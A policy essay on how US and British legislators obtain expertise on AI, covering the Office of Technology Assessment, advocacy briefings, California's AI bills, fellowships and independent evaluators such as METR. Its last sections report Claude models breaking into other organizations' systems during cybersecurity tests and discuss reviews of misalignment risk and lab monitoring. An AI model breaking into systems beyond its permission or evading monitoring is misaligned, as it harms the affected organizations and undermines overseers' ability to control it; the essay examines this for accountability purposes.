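Dividing the board evenly between the parties did not win the office much trust at first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) recounts that board members had their own aides working inside the office. By 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a *New York Times* columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. The board then stepped back from hiring and from choosing the expert panels. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, tried to avoid partisan fights. In 1984 the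 office refused a Pentagon request to withdraw a paper on missile defense.

### Why Congress closed it

The Republican majority that ended the OTA's funding in 1995 had promised smaller government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), critics said that the office's reports were too slow to keep up with legislation, cost too much and sometimes showed bias, and that the office served only a narrow group in Congress. They mainly argued that it duplicated the work of other bodies, and that Congress could turn instead to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the National Academies or universities.

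*Demand is the Hard Part* argues that the office closed because too few members ever used it. Request counts in *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) support this. Between 1990 and 1995, the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology requested 55 reports, while the Small Business Committee requested one. The 1972 law made it likely that few members would use the office, since ordinary members could not request studies themselves.

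Weak demand can't fully explain the OTA's closure, though, because the same majority also cut House committee staff, which every committee used. More users would have made the office harder to close, but might not have saved it.

Congress has not funded the Office of Technology Assessment for three decades, but it never repealed the 1972 law that created the office. The U.S. Code section *Technology Assessment Board* (2024) still describes the office's 13-seat board.

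### Who testified after the closure

Moran says the closure promoted "deference to private industry". If it made committees more dependent on outsiders, the change might show in which witnesses they called to hearings. Ban and colleagues collected records of 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018, with 755,540 witnesses. They had affiliations for about 97% of the witnesses and sorted those witnesses into 18 types.

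| Group | Share of witnesses | Types within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 25.0% | One type |
| Business | 17.0% | Corporations 8.9%, trade associations 6.5%, agriculture 1.6% |
| State and local bodies | 11.6% | Governments 10.6%, schools 1.1% |
| Congress and its agencies | 9.8% | One type |
| Membership associations | 9.4% | One type |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5% | One type |
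| Nonprofits | 7.5% | One type |
| Labor unions | 2.3% | One type |
| Other | 8.9% | Citizens 2.8%, health care 1.7%, lawyers and lobbyists 1.3%, Native American groups 1.2%, courts 0.9%, religious groups 0.6%, international bodies 0.4% |

Ban and colleagues also counted how often witnesses in House hearings used words typical of policy analysis. Federal officials and researchers used them most, and individual citizens and religious groups used them least. The gap is modest. In testimony of average length, about 1,900 words, an official would use 32 more of these words than a citizen.

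The mix of witnesses at House committee hearings varied with whether the committee was considering a particular bill. When a committee was exploring a subject and still deciding what the problem was, researchers' share of the witnesses was 1.9 percentage points higher than at hearings on a bill, and corporations' share was 1.6 points higher. At hearings on a bill, committees called more trade associations, unions and membership groups.

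Testimony at this stage can end up in a bill. In *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban, Park and You quote Senator Richard Blumenthal telling witnesses in September 2023 that he could tie proposals in his AI framework to "specific comments made by Sam Altman or others". He may have been flattering the witnesses, but he had already published the legislative plan he was describing.

When the president's party did not control the House, federal officials' share of witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points and researchers' share rose by about 2. If that pattern holds in 2027, House Democrats will call more academics and fewer Trump administration officials to testify about AI.

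To measure the effect of the OTA's closure, Ban and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. They took the two committees that had relied on the OTA most, Energy and Commerce and Science, and compared them with the other House committees before and after 1995. If R is researchers' average share of the witnesses at a hearing, the estimated effect is

effect = (R after − R before, in the two committees) − (R after − R before, in the others)

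Anything that changed every committee's witness list by the same amount cancels out. The full version also adjusts for each hearing's subject and a few other features.

One might expect committees that had lost their in-house experts to invite more experts from outside. They invited fewer.

| Congress | Change in researchers' share, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 1995–96 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.2) |
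| 1997–98 | −1.7 (−3.4 to −0.1) |
| 1999–2000 | −3.7 (−5.7 to −1.7) |

Researchers made up 7.3% of witnesses before the closure, so even the smallest of these changes is a 24% drop from that level. In the three Congresses before 1995, the trend in the two committees did not differ detectably from the trend in the rest.

Ban and colleagues attribute this to OTA staff, who knew the scientists and helped committees sort through competing expert opinions. A committee without that help has more trouble finding the right professor and preparing her to testify. If they are right, having experts on staff makes it easier for a legislature to use outside experts. A study that Congress ordered in 2018 found a related gap. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), people interviewed for the study wanted a "standing roster of experts" to replace the contact lists that individual offices keep.

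The test's most serious weakness is that it rests on two committees. The usual methods tend to give confidence intervals that are too narrow when so few groups receive the treatment. Anything else that happened to those two committees in 1995 could also explain the result. For example, every House committee got a Republican chair that year, but a new chair might change the witness list more at a hearing on pollution than at one on veterans' pensions.

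The staff cuts also complicate the comparison. All committees lost staff, but the cuts cancel out only if they affected every committee's witness list equally. A committee that needs scientists probably loses more when it loses the aides who find them. Ban and colleagues think the cuts help explain why the two committees couldn't make up for the loss of the OTA, so their estimate is best read as the combined effect of losing the OTA and the staff.

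The 24% also depends on the starting point. If 7.3% is the average for all House committees, the two heavy users started about 4 points higher, according to the regression, and the smallest drop would be closer to 15%.

Moran's claim about industry remains untested. The test covers only researchers' share of witness seats and the total number of witnesses, so it can't show whether companies gained the share that researchers lost.

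### What Congress has now

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) began assessing technologies in 2002 and had published 16 assessments by 2019. That year, at Congress's direction, it set up a science and technology team of 49 people and planned to expand it to 140. The team now has more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told the publication Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

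The Congressional Research Service can respond more personally, with specialists who advise aides one to one and will make recommendations if asked. AIP reports that demand exceeds what they can supply. They also have to cover every subject Congress deals with. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* uses this to argue for a new office, and describes GAO as mainly an evaluator of existing programs. That description leaves out GAO's technology team, so the gap is somewhat smaller than the federation suggests.

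### Bills to bring the office back

On October 29, 2026, Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to rebuild the OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, joined him. Obernolte and Don Beyer, one of the Democrats, had also sponsored major AI safety proposals that year.

The office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplication (Will 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*). Both requirements respond to complaints from 1995. A 2019 version also addressed the original office's narrow following by letting any member request an assessment (AIP, *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*).

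Earlier revival bills failed, and this one was introduced with about two months left in the session and no funding attached. R Street's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* reports lingering doubts, especially among conservatives, about how well the OTA worked and its political baggage. Kosar thinks Congress could pay for more expertise at any time but doesn't seem to want to, partly because voters assume it already has too many staff.

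The sums that supporters have requested are far below what the old office cost:

| Office or proposal | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| OTA when it closed | $22 million |
| The same in today's dollars | $45 million |
| Zach Graves's estimate for a modern equivalent | About $100 million |
| Recent requests to revive the OTA | $6 million |
| Draft bill for GAO's technology team | $13.4 million |

Graves, of the Foundation for American Innovation, gave his estimate to Transformer. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but it was not in the final law. Thirty-four representatives asked for the same amount in 2025, according to CSRL's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*. At the old OTA's cost per person, $6 million would pay for about 27 people to cover all of science and technology, with perhaps three or four working on AI.

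The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, published two alternatives in July 2026. Its *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would write GAO's technology team into law, open it to requests from any member, and let it hire AI specialists outside the normal civil service rules. The act authorizes $13.4 million, which would cover about 60 people at the OTA's cost per person. The team already employs more people than that, so the act would secure its position more than enlarge it.

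The commission's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create a science adviser for Congress, chosen from the staff of GAO's team and the Congressional Research Service. The adviser's office would answer members' questions, help committees recruit technical staff and lend them its own staff. It would also hold monthly briefings "with contributions from leaders in technology industries", which could give the labs an official platform for briefings like those they already offer in private.

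### Parliaments that kept their offices

Germany's parliament has a technology assessment office that an outside research institute runs under contract. Transformer reports that the office released a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT's launch, which made Germany one of the first countries with a parliamentary study on the subject. The timing counters the complaint that such offices are always slow, but it doesn't show that members of the Bundestag read the study or acted differently because of it.

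Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) specializes in short briefings for members of both houses. In the European Parliament, a panel of members known as STOA commissions longer studies, mostly from outside researchers. Short briefings suit a member with a debate next week, while longer studies suit a committee that expects to work on a law for years. The OTA was closer to STOA, but the two-week deadline in Takano's bill would make its successor more like POST.

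These offices have an easier job than an American one would. Kosar points out that civil servants in the executive branch do much of the policy development in parliamentary systems, while Congress has to write the laws itself. A good four-page briefing may be enough for a British backbencher deciding what to ask a minister, but a congressional aide drafting the definition of a frontier model needs someone to review the draft.

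### What an office could offer that a lab doesn't

The OTA mostly produced reports, which are less useful to a busy office than a lab's help with an amendment. Takano wants the new office to give members "informed and unbiased feedback on legislation", as he says in U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). This would help members directly with bills, if the office had enough staff. Lending staff to committees, as the Tech CONNECT Act proposes, comes closest to what a lobbyist provides.

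None of these offices could enter a lab and test a model. But the 1972 law lets the OTA's board subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote. A revived board could use this power to demand a lab's unpublished test results. The subpoena would need votes from seven of the board's 12 voting members, and so at least one from each party.

A subpoena can obtain only records that exist and that the board knows to ask for. Congressional committees can already issue subpoenas, so the OTA's main contribution would be staff who know which tests a lab is likely to have run. The 1972 law bars the OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, but it could pay an outside organization to test a model if the AI lab gave access. The OTA could also ask the government's AI testers for their findings, since the law requires federal agencies to provide information it requests.

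Public funding frees the office to study risks that labs tend to neglect, such as deskilling, addiction to chatbots or the concentration of power. But under the old rules, many of the requests came from committee chairs, who belong to the majority party. If the majority preferred to ignore a risk, a board member or a determined director would have to push for a study of it.

The evenly divided board seems to have protected the content of the OTA's reports fairly well after 1979, but it couldn't protect the office's budget. The new proposals have similar weaknesses. Either chamber could remove the Tech CONNECT Act's science adviser by a simple resolution, so a party that controlled one chamber could do it alone. Takano's bill would allow scientists on leave from universities or industry to serve for up to a year. An engineer on leave from OpenAI might know what to ask about its models but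 hesitate to ask because they expected to return to the company.

Zelizer's in-person briefings on veterans' bills influenced legislators, but nobody has run a comparable test of a technology office's reports.

### Hiring for the committees instead

Congress could spend the same money on technical staff for its committees. At the median salary for a Senate committee's professional staff, $6 million would pay about 54 people, before benefits and office costs. These aides would work on bills every day and know what the chair could accept. They would supply the labor that a report-writing office lacks, and they could tell when a definition suggested by a lab would have effects that weren't obvious.

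AI specialists on committee staff would work for either the majority or the minority, so one hired by a Republican chair in 2026 might be out of work in January 2027 if the majority changed. A single specialist can't cover biological weapons, computer security and labor markets. Committees that hired separately would also pay several people to learn the same things. At the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Experts Needed* (2019) hearing, its chair, Eddie Bernice Johnson, said committee staff were "not a replacement for OTA", the Office of Technology Assessment.

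The 1995 evidence suggests that committees benefit most from having both their own specialists and a shared office, because staff need experts to call, who in turn need someone to use their answers. If Congress will spend only $6 million, though, committee specialists seem like the better use of it. A 27-person office covering all of science could give each committee very little time on AI, and GAO's larger team can already write the reports. The case for a shared office is much stronger with something like the OTA's old budget, which could pay for several specialists on each major risk and keep them when the majority changed.

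## Briefings, draft bills and fellows from civil society

Congress would have to fund its own experts, but nonprofits already offer theirs for free. Few of these groups make campaign donations. Hall and Deardorff expected like-minded legislators to meet with them anyway, because a group can help with research and drafting even if it can't help with reelection. On AI, such groups brief legislators, help write bills and place fellows in congressional offices.

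### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, began briefing British politicians in late 2024 without any contacts in Parliament. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she had given 140 first briefings by February 2026, 126 to politicians directly and 14 only to their staff.

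ControlAI asked the politicians to sign a short statement noting that scientists and AI executives have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, warning that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asking the UK to deliver the binding regulation it has promised. Staffers and MPs who saw the text early told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, 125 politicians had signed by May 5, 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

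The group has since expanded to other countries. The Canadian figures below are from Ishual (2026), *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, and the others are from lgonza.

| Country | ControlAI's briefings | Politicians who backed its statement |
|---|---|---|
| UK | More than 160 meetings by May 2026 | 125 |
| Canada | More than 135 lawmakers by November 2026 | More than 40 |
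| US | 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 offices, in about nine months | Not given |

In Britain, about 48.5% of the politicians who did not yet support the campaign when they met ControlAI went on to sign. This figure does not measure how many the briefings persuaded, because politicians chose whether to meet. ControlAI wrote to politicians widely, and those who accepted a meeting were probably already more worried about extinction, or at least more curious, than those who ignored the email.

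ControlAI also had no comparison group. Of the politicians it briefed, 48.5% signed the statement. If 30% would have signed after simply being sent it, the briefings added 18.5 percentage points. If only 5% would have, they added 43.5. To know which is closer, ControlAI would have needed a group of equally willing politicians who received the statement but no briefing. Zelizer's estimate that briefings on veterans' bills raised support by 5.4 points is a difference between briefed and unbriefed groups, so it can't be compared with the 48.5%.

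Some politicians evidently signed without a briefing. Even if all of the 160 or so meetings had been with people who did not yet support the campaign, a conversion rate of 48.5% would give about 78 signatures, leaving more than 40 unexplained. lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. García Martínez thinks colleagues mattered a lot, because once 40 or 50 politicians had signed, they began introducing others and meetings became easier to get. If she is right, the conversion rate understates the effect of the briefings, because one briefing could lead to several signatures.

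Politicians may also have signed for different reasons. A member of the governing Labour Party could have signed because she feared extinction or because she wanted her government to keep its promise.

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds that it recruited unusually fast for its size, with about three people working on Parliament. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the EU, won 87 MPs in about a year. But AI was in the news throughout ControlAI's campaign, and García Martínez herself says that deepfakes and the speed of AI development made politicians more receptive. lgonza and a co-writer also belong to a community that works with ControlAI, which they disclose, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft.

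ControlAI could get better evidence with little extra work. It has far more politicians to contact than it can meet in a month, so it could contact them in random order and compare those it has already approached with those it hasn't yet.

### From signatures to bills

The British supporters' later actions are better evidence of a subsidy than their signatures. In March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. He drafted it with ControlAI's input, and 11 MPs from three parties cosponsored it. In September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Three days later, ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban,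 No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government declined.

Burnham's ministers had been hearing mostly from industry. lgonza counted 314 meetings on AI between industry and ministers at the British technology department over five quarters, and calculates that industry voices outnumbered all others there by 8.7 to 1. ControlAI had no recorded meetings with those ministers and mostly briefed backbenchers, who have little say over what the government proposes. lgonza acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because it sets industry's meetings with ministers against a campaign aimed at Parliament. The industry figures are also a lower bound, since they leave out meetings with ordinary MPs, which nobody has to disclose. Judging by recorded meetings alone, the two sides mostly lobbied different people, as Hall and Deardorff expected rival lobbies to do.

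ControlAI also gets voters to write to their representatives, and says it has helped people in the US send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. In Hall and Deardorff's theory, this makes the issue more important to a legislator but, unlike a briefing, doesn't save her any time. Their example is a campaign by the American Lung Association that teaches parents how air pollution harms children with asthma. A legislator who already wants cleaner air works harder for it once parents are paying attention. An opponent probably won't change her vote, but she may do less to fight clean-air rules so that fewer parents notice.

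Universities offer briefings with less pressure. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) runs an annual boot camp for congressional staff, according to Transformer. A course can teach an aide which questions to ask a lobbyist, and it doesn't have to end with a request for her boss's signature, but it doesn't reduce her workload when she returns to the office.

### California's two attempts

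Congress does not require anyone to disclose who wrote a clause in a bill. In California, committee reports name a bill's "sponsor," which is usually an outside group that proposed the bill and helps the legislator who carries it.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists three sponsors for SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill on the safety of the largest AI models: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth group. The bill would have required developers to adopt safety and security protocols and allowed the state attorney general to sue those that did not comply.

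Support from scientists gave California's SB 1047 credibility. Senator Scott Wiener's office published a statement by Geoffrey Hinton, who did early work on the methods behind ChatGPT, calling for "legislation with real teeth". Yoshua Bengio argued for the bill in an op-ed. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* warned that the bill would limit access to future open models, which safety researchers need. OpenAI also opposed it, arguing that the federal government should set such rules.

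In July 2024, Anthropic told legislators that it did not support the bill as written but would if they made a series of substantial changes. Wiener then dropped a planned government oversight body, partly on Anthropic's advice, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed, and that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain.

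Three nonprofits backed the bill from the start, but a lab that had not endorsed it still got many of the changes it wanted. Most of the industry opposed Wiener, so even lukewarm support from one lab was probably valuable to him. The nonprofits' help gave them much more influence over the first draft than over the final one.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked a group of academics to study how California should regulate frontier models. Wiener tried again the next year with SB 53. Encode AI, formerly Encode Justice, sponsored the new bill with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. It said Wiener's July amendments drew on the academics' recommendations (Encode AI, 2025).

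SB 53 requires the biggest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the first large AI company to support it, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. A California Assembly analysis lists the changes:

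- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost the whistleblower protections.
- Some kinds of incident now count only if they cause harm.
- Developers no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally, though they must give the state confidential summaries.
- Cities and counties may not pass their own rules on frontier models.

The change concerning internal models most affects what legislators know about AI risk, because a confidential summary sent to a state office doesn't help a legislator, or the nonprofit advising her, check what a lab says about its unreleased models.

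Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The same senator and two of the same sponsors had failed with a bill a year earlier, so free drafting help can't explain why this one became law. SB 53 required less of developers, drew on experts the governor had chosen, and had a lab's endorsement, any of which could have made the difference.

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the State Assembly, is a computer scientist, so he needed less help with the technology. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. California's nonprofits therefore still had some influence in New York, because their bill had passed first.

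### Fellows in congressional offices

A fellow may spend a year in government, far longer than the hour a briefing takes. The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress places technologists in members' offices. Both are privately funded. The Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship instead trains mid-career people who already work in Congress or the administration.

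A placed fellow is a large subsidy, because a House office with two or three policy aides gains a third to a half more policy staff when one arrives. She works on bills under the member's direction and can tell the office whether a lab's suggested definition would exempt the lab's next model. Her arrival will also free some staff time for other issues, since the aide who used to cover AI can hand it over and go back to health care. But few offices had anyone spending much time on AI before, so most of her work on the subject is probably work the office wouldn't otherwise have done.

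In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long worried about AI catastrophes, was funding Horizon fellows in congressional offices that dealt with AI. Critics objected that this funding drew Congress's attention to human extinction and away from present harms such as discrimination. Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda and did not choose fellows for their views on long-term risk.

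That reply deals with only part of the objection. A program that recruits people who want to work on AI will push AI up an office's agenda even if the fellows disagree about everything else. Some applicants will also have chosen the field because they fear catastrophe, so the program could end up with many such fellows without selecting for them. Whether this is bad depends on how serious the danger is. If Congress had been paying too little attention to catastrophic risk, the fellows may have corrected a mistake.

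Industry funding for fellowships raises the same problem. In December 2023, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Transformer notes that some people think such fellowships have too many links to the tech industry.

House rules bar offices from giving a privately paid fellow duties that would benefit her sponsor. The rule is fairly easy to apply to an engineer sponsored by a chipmaker, who should not work on chip exports. It is much harder to apply when the sponsor is a foundation that sells nothing and wants Congress to take AI risk seriously, because almost any work on AI safety could advance the foundation's aims. A strict reading would keep the fellow from the work she came to do, and a loose one would hardly restrict her.

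Nonprofit programs can also bring policymakers advice from companies. The Foundation for American Innovation co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers that offers dinners, sessions with experts and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Staff on these trips hear from much the same people as the aides whom the industry's trade group flew to Austin. A nonprofit host may be more willing than the trade group to invite the companies' critics as well, depending partly on who pays.

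Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, especially if they persuade technically skilled people to stay in government. But he asks why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself". A fellow who stays becomes an ordinary employee and no longer depends on a sponsor, though she may earn much less than a lab would pay her.

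### Who cites evidence to federal agencies

Researchers can't compare the memos that lobbyists and nonprofits send to congressional offices, because nobody publishes them, but comments to federal agencies are mostly public. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They left out comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, and kept 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited.

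A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Civil society comments of the same length cited 2.32 times as many (95% interval 1.83 to 2.95), and university comments cited 2.40 times as many. The difference was largest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms, so companies may leave the formal arguments to their associations.

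These counts don't show that businesses told the agencies less. A lab describing its own unpublished tests has nothing to cite, but it may be giving an agency the facts that are hardest to get elsewhere. The business group also includes many firms that train no frontier models.

Civil society groups cite many kinds of evidence, and Tran and colleagues conclude from this that the groups act as "honest brokers", experts who widen the choices open to policymakers. That conclusion goes beyond their data because, as they acknowledge, they did not look at how commenters used the sources they cited. A group could cite court cases, government reports and 30 research papers, all in support of a single ban.

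Many commenters also cited themselves. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 38 made 54.8% of all the self-citations. They included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. An official who wants independent evidence therefore has to check who wrote the sources, whatever type of organization cites them.

The study also could not measure whether the evidence changed anything, because many of the 40 proceedings have not led to a regulation. Tran and colleagues cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies are legally required to consider comments on their proposed rules, but members of Congress don't have to read a nonprofit's memo.

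Legislators who do read the research may use only what suits them. Tran and colleagues also describe a study by Furnas and others of the science that congressional committees and think tanks cite. Only 5% of the papers were cited on both sides of the party divide. A nonprofit with excellent evidence may therefore be supplying it mostly to allies, much as Hall and Deardorff would expect.

### When the donor stays in the background

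Officials trust nonprofits partly because they expect nonprofits to disagree with companies. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens to this disagreement when companies give nonprofits money. It matches comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of donations by the foundations of large US companies.

Bertrand and colleagues found that in the year after a company's gift, a nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that the company had also commented on. The two comments also tended to be more alike than others on the same rule. Both patterns held when the researchers compared the same company and nonprofit across years, so a long-standing shared interest can't fully explain them. When a recent grantee had commented, the agency's discussion of its final rule was also closer to the company's comment.

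One explanation is that nonprofits change what they say in return for money. Bertrand and colleagues describe a $1 million gift from the Coca-Cola Foundation to an association of children's dentists, which had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay and later described the evidence as "unclear". Another is that companies find nonprofits that already agree with them and pay for the time to write a comment, much as they can support sympathetic academics. The similar wording gives some support to the first explanation, but a company could produce the same pattern by choosing its grantees carefully enough.

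Even if every nonprofit is sincere, an official who doesn't know about the gift will give the comment too much weight. Suppose a legislator thinks a bill has a 50% chance of being good, and each nonprofit is twice as likely to endorse a good bill as a bad one. One endorsement doubles the odds and raises her confidence to 67%. Three independent endorsements raise it to 89%. But if one donor chose all three groups because they agree, and they would always endorse the same bills, the second and third endorsements add nothing and her confidence should stay at 67%.

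The same reasoning applies to foundations that worry about AI. When SB 1047 was before the legislature, Garry Tan, the head of the startup investor Y Combinator, dismissed a list of its supporters with ties to effective altruism, a movement that puts great weight on the risk of extinction. Fortune (2024) reports that the list included groups funded by Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and that Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety. Tan had a point that these groups' endorsements were not fully independent of each other. But his objection does not apply to the labor organizations that also supported the bill, and it does not show whether the bill was good.

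These donors also have ties to the labs. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, both invested early in Anthropic. A legislator who consults one of their grantees about an Anthropic proposal may get honest advice, but she should know about the investments before treating the advice as independent.

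## Independent evaluators as a source for legislators

Few nonprofits can tell a legislator whether a lab's account of its own models is true. In 2026, Anthropic wrote to Congress about incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company blamed a mistake in the test setup rather than "misaligned goals" (goals its developers did not intend). According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it later walked the letter back. An aide who read the letter could not have judged its accuracy, because the evidence was in transcripts she had no right to see.

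Independent evaluators, organizations outside the labs that test models or review safety claims, can sometimes see such evidence. One is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. A lab can discover new facts even while preparing material for METR. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three of the break-ins after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious.

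### From the model to the hearing room

A lab can limit an evaluator's finding at almost every stage before a legislator hears it. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic is an example. On August 14, Anthropic published a report on the risks of the models it had as of July 15, and three METR researchers reviewed the section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They therefore checked the report's argument and ran no new tests on the models.

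Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review or veto its publication, and did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all its conclusions.

| Stage | How a lab can limit the finding | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | It chooses which models and documents the evaluator sees | METR saw one internal report for its October review and much more for a November one |
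| Time | It supplies material late or allows little time | METR's reviews of the July models came out on October 20 and November 5 |
| Payment | It pays the evaluator and can hire another next time | The White House told developers to hire their own auditors by December 31 |
| Lab's review | It asks for changes or redacts passages | Anthropic's comments led to minor changes |
| Publication | It withholds consent | Anthropic had a veto in October and did not use it |
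| Briefing or hearing | It holds the evaluator to a promise of confidentiality | An evaluator generally can't tell a senator in private what it has agreed to keep secret |

A lab's power to block unfavorable reviews weakens a favorable review less than one might expect. Suppose a lab's safety claim has a 50% chance of being sound, and an evaluator judges such claims correctly 80% of the time. A legislator who reads a favorable review can be 80% confident in the claim, even if the lab would have blocked an unfavorable review. The veto does harm by keeping unfavorable reviews from her, just as a lab can keep its own test results from her by not disclosing them.

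A lab could also commission three reviews and release only a favorable one. If the evaluators' mistakes were independent, an unsound claim would get at least one favorable review about 49% of the time. A legislator who knew the lab did this should be only about 67% confident that the claim is sound.

METR has since negotiated terms that help with this. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. Legislators still can't read the redacted material, but such a disclosure lets them know when to ask for it.

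### What METR concluded in October

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends the estimate with eight claims, which are roughly that its models probably can't do much harm in secret, that they are unlikely to have goals that would lead them to try, and that its monitoring and security would probably stop them. The report also includes a review of the argument by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and so not an independent reviewer.

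METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that METR's own methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

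METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic matters more than the agreement itself, because models are becoming more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance that a model is capable of secretly causing a catastrophe, a 10% chance that it would try if it could, and a 50% chance that nobody would stop it. The overall risk is 0.1%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2.5%, 25 times as high. A lawmaker who remembered only that METR had agreed with Anthropic would be badly misled about the later model's risk.

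A careful reader of the review could learn that the company's case depended heavily on limits that might not last, and that unpublished evidence made its monitoring look worse. The review didn't disclose the withheld examples, so she couldn't judge whether METR had read them correctly. It also covered only the models of mid-July, which were three months old when it came out. But it gave her something specific to ask Anthropic for that she would not otherwise have known to request.

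METR had much better access for its November review, which dealt with AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. We can't tell whether the extra access caused this disagreement, since the two reviews covered different dangers.

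Reviews can also correct a lab's evidence. In May, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic's February risk report had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR found the report's evidence inadequate and accepted its conclusion that the risk was very low only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so a legislative aide can see what the company originally got wrong.

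### Can a lab's guest be independent?

In September, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, "employee-like access" to Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't revoke.

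The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, but Anthropic could end METR's access at any time unless a contract or a law prevented it. METR is also close to the industry. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

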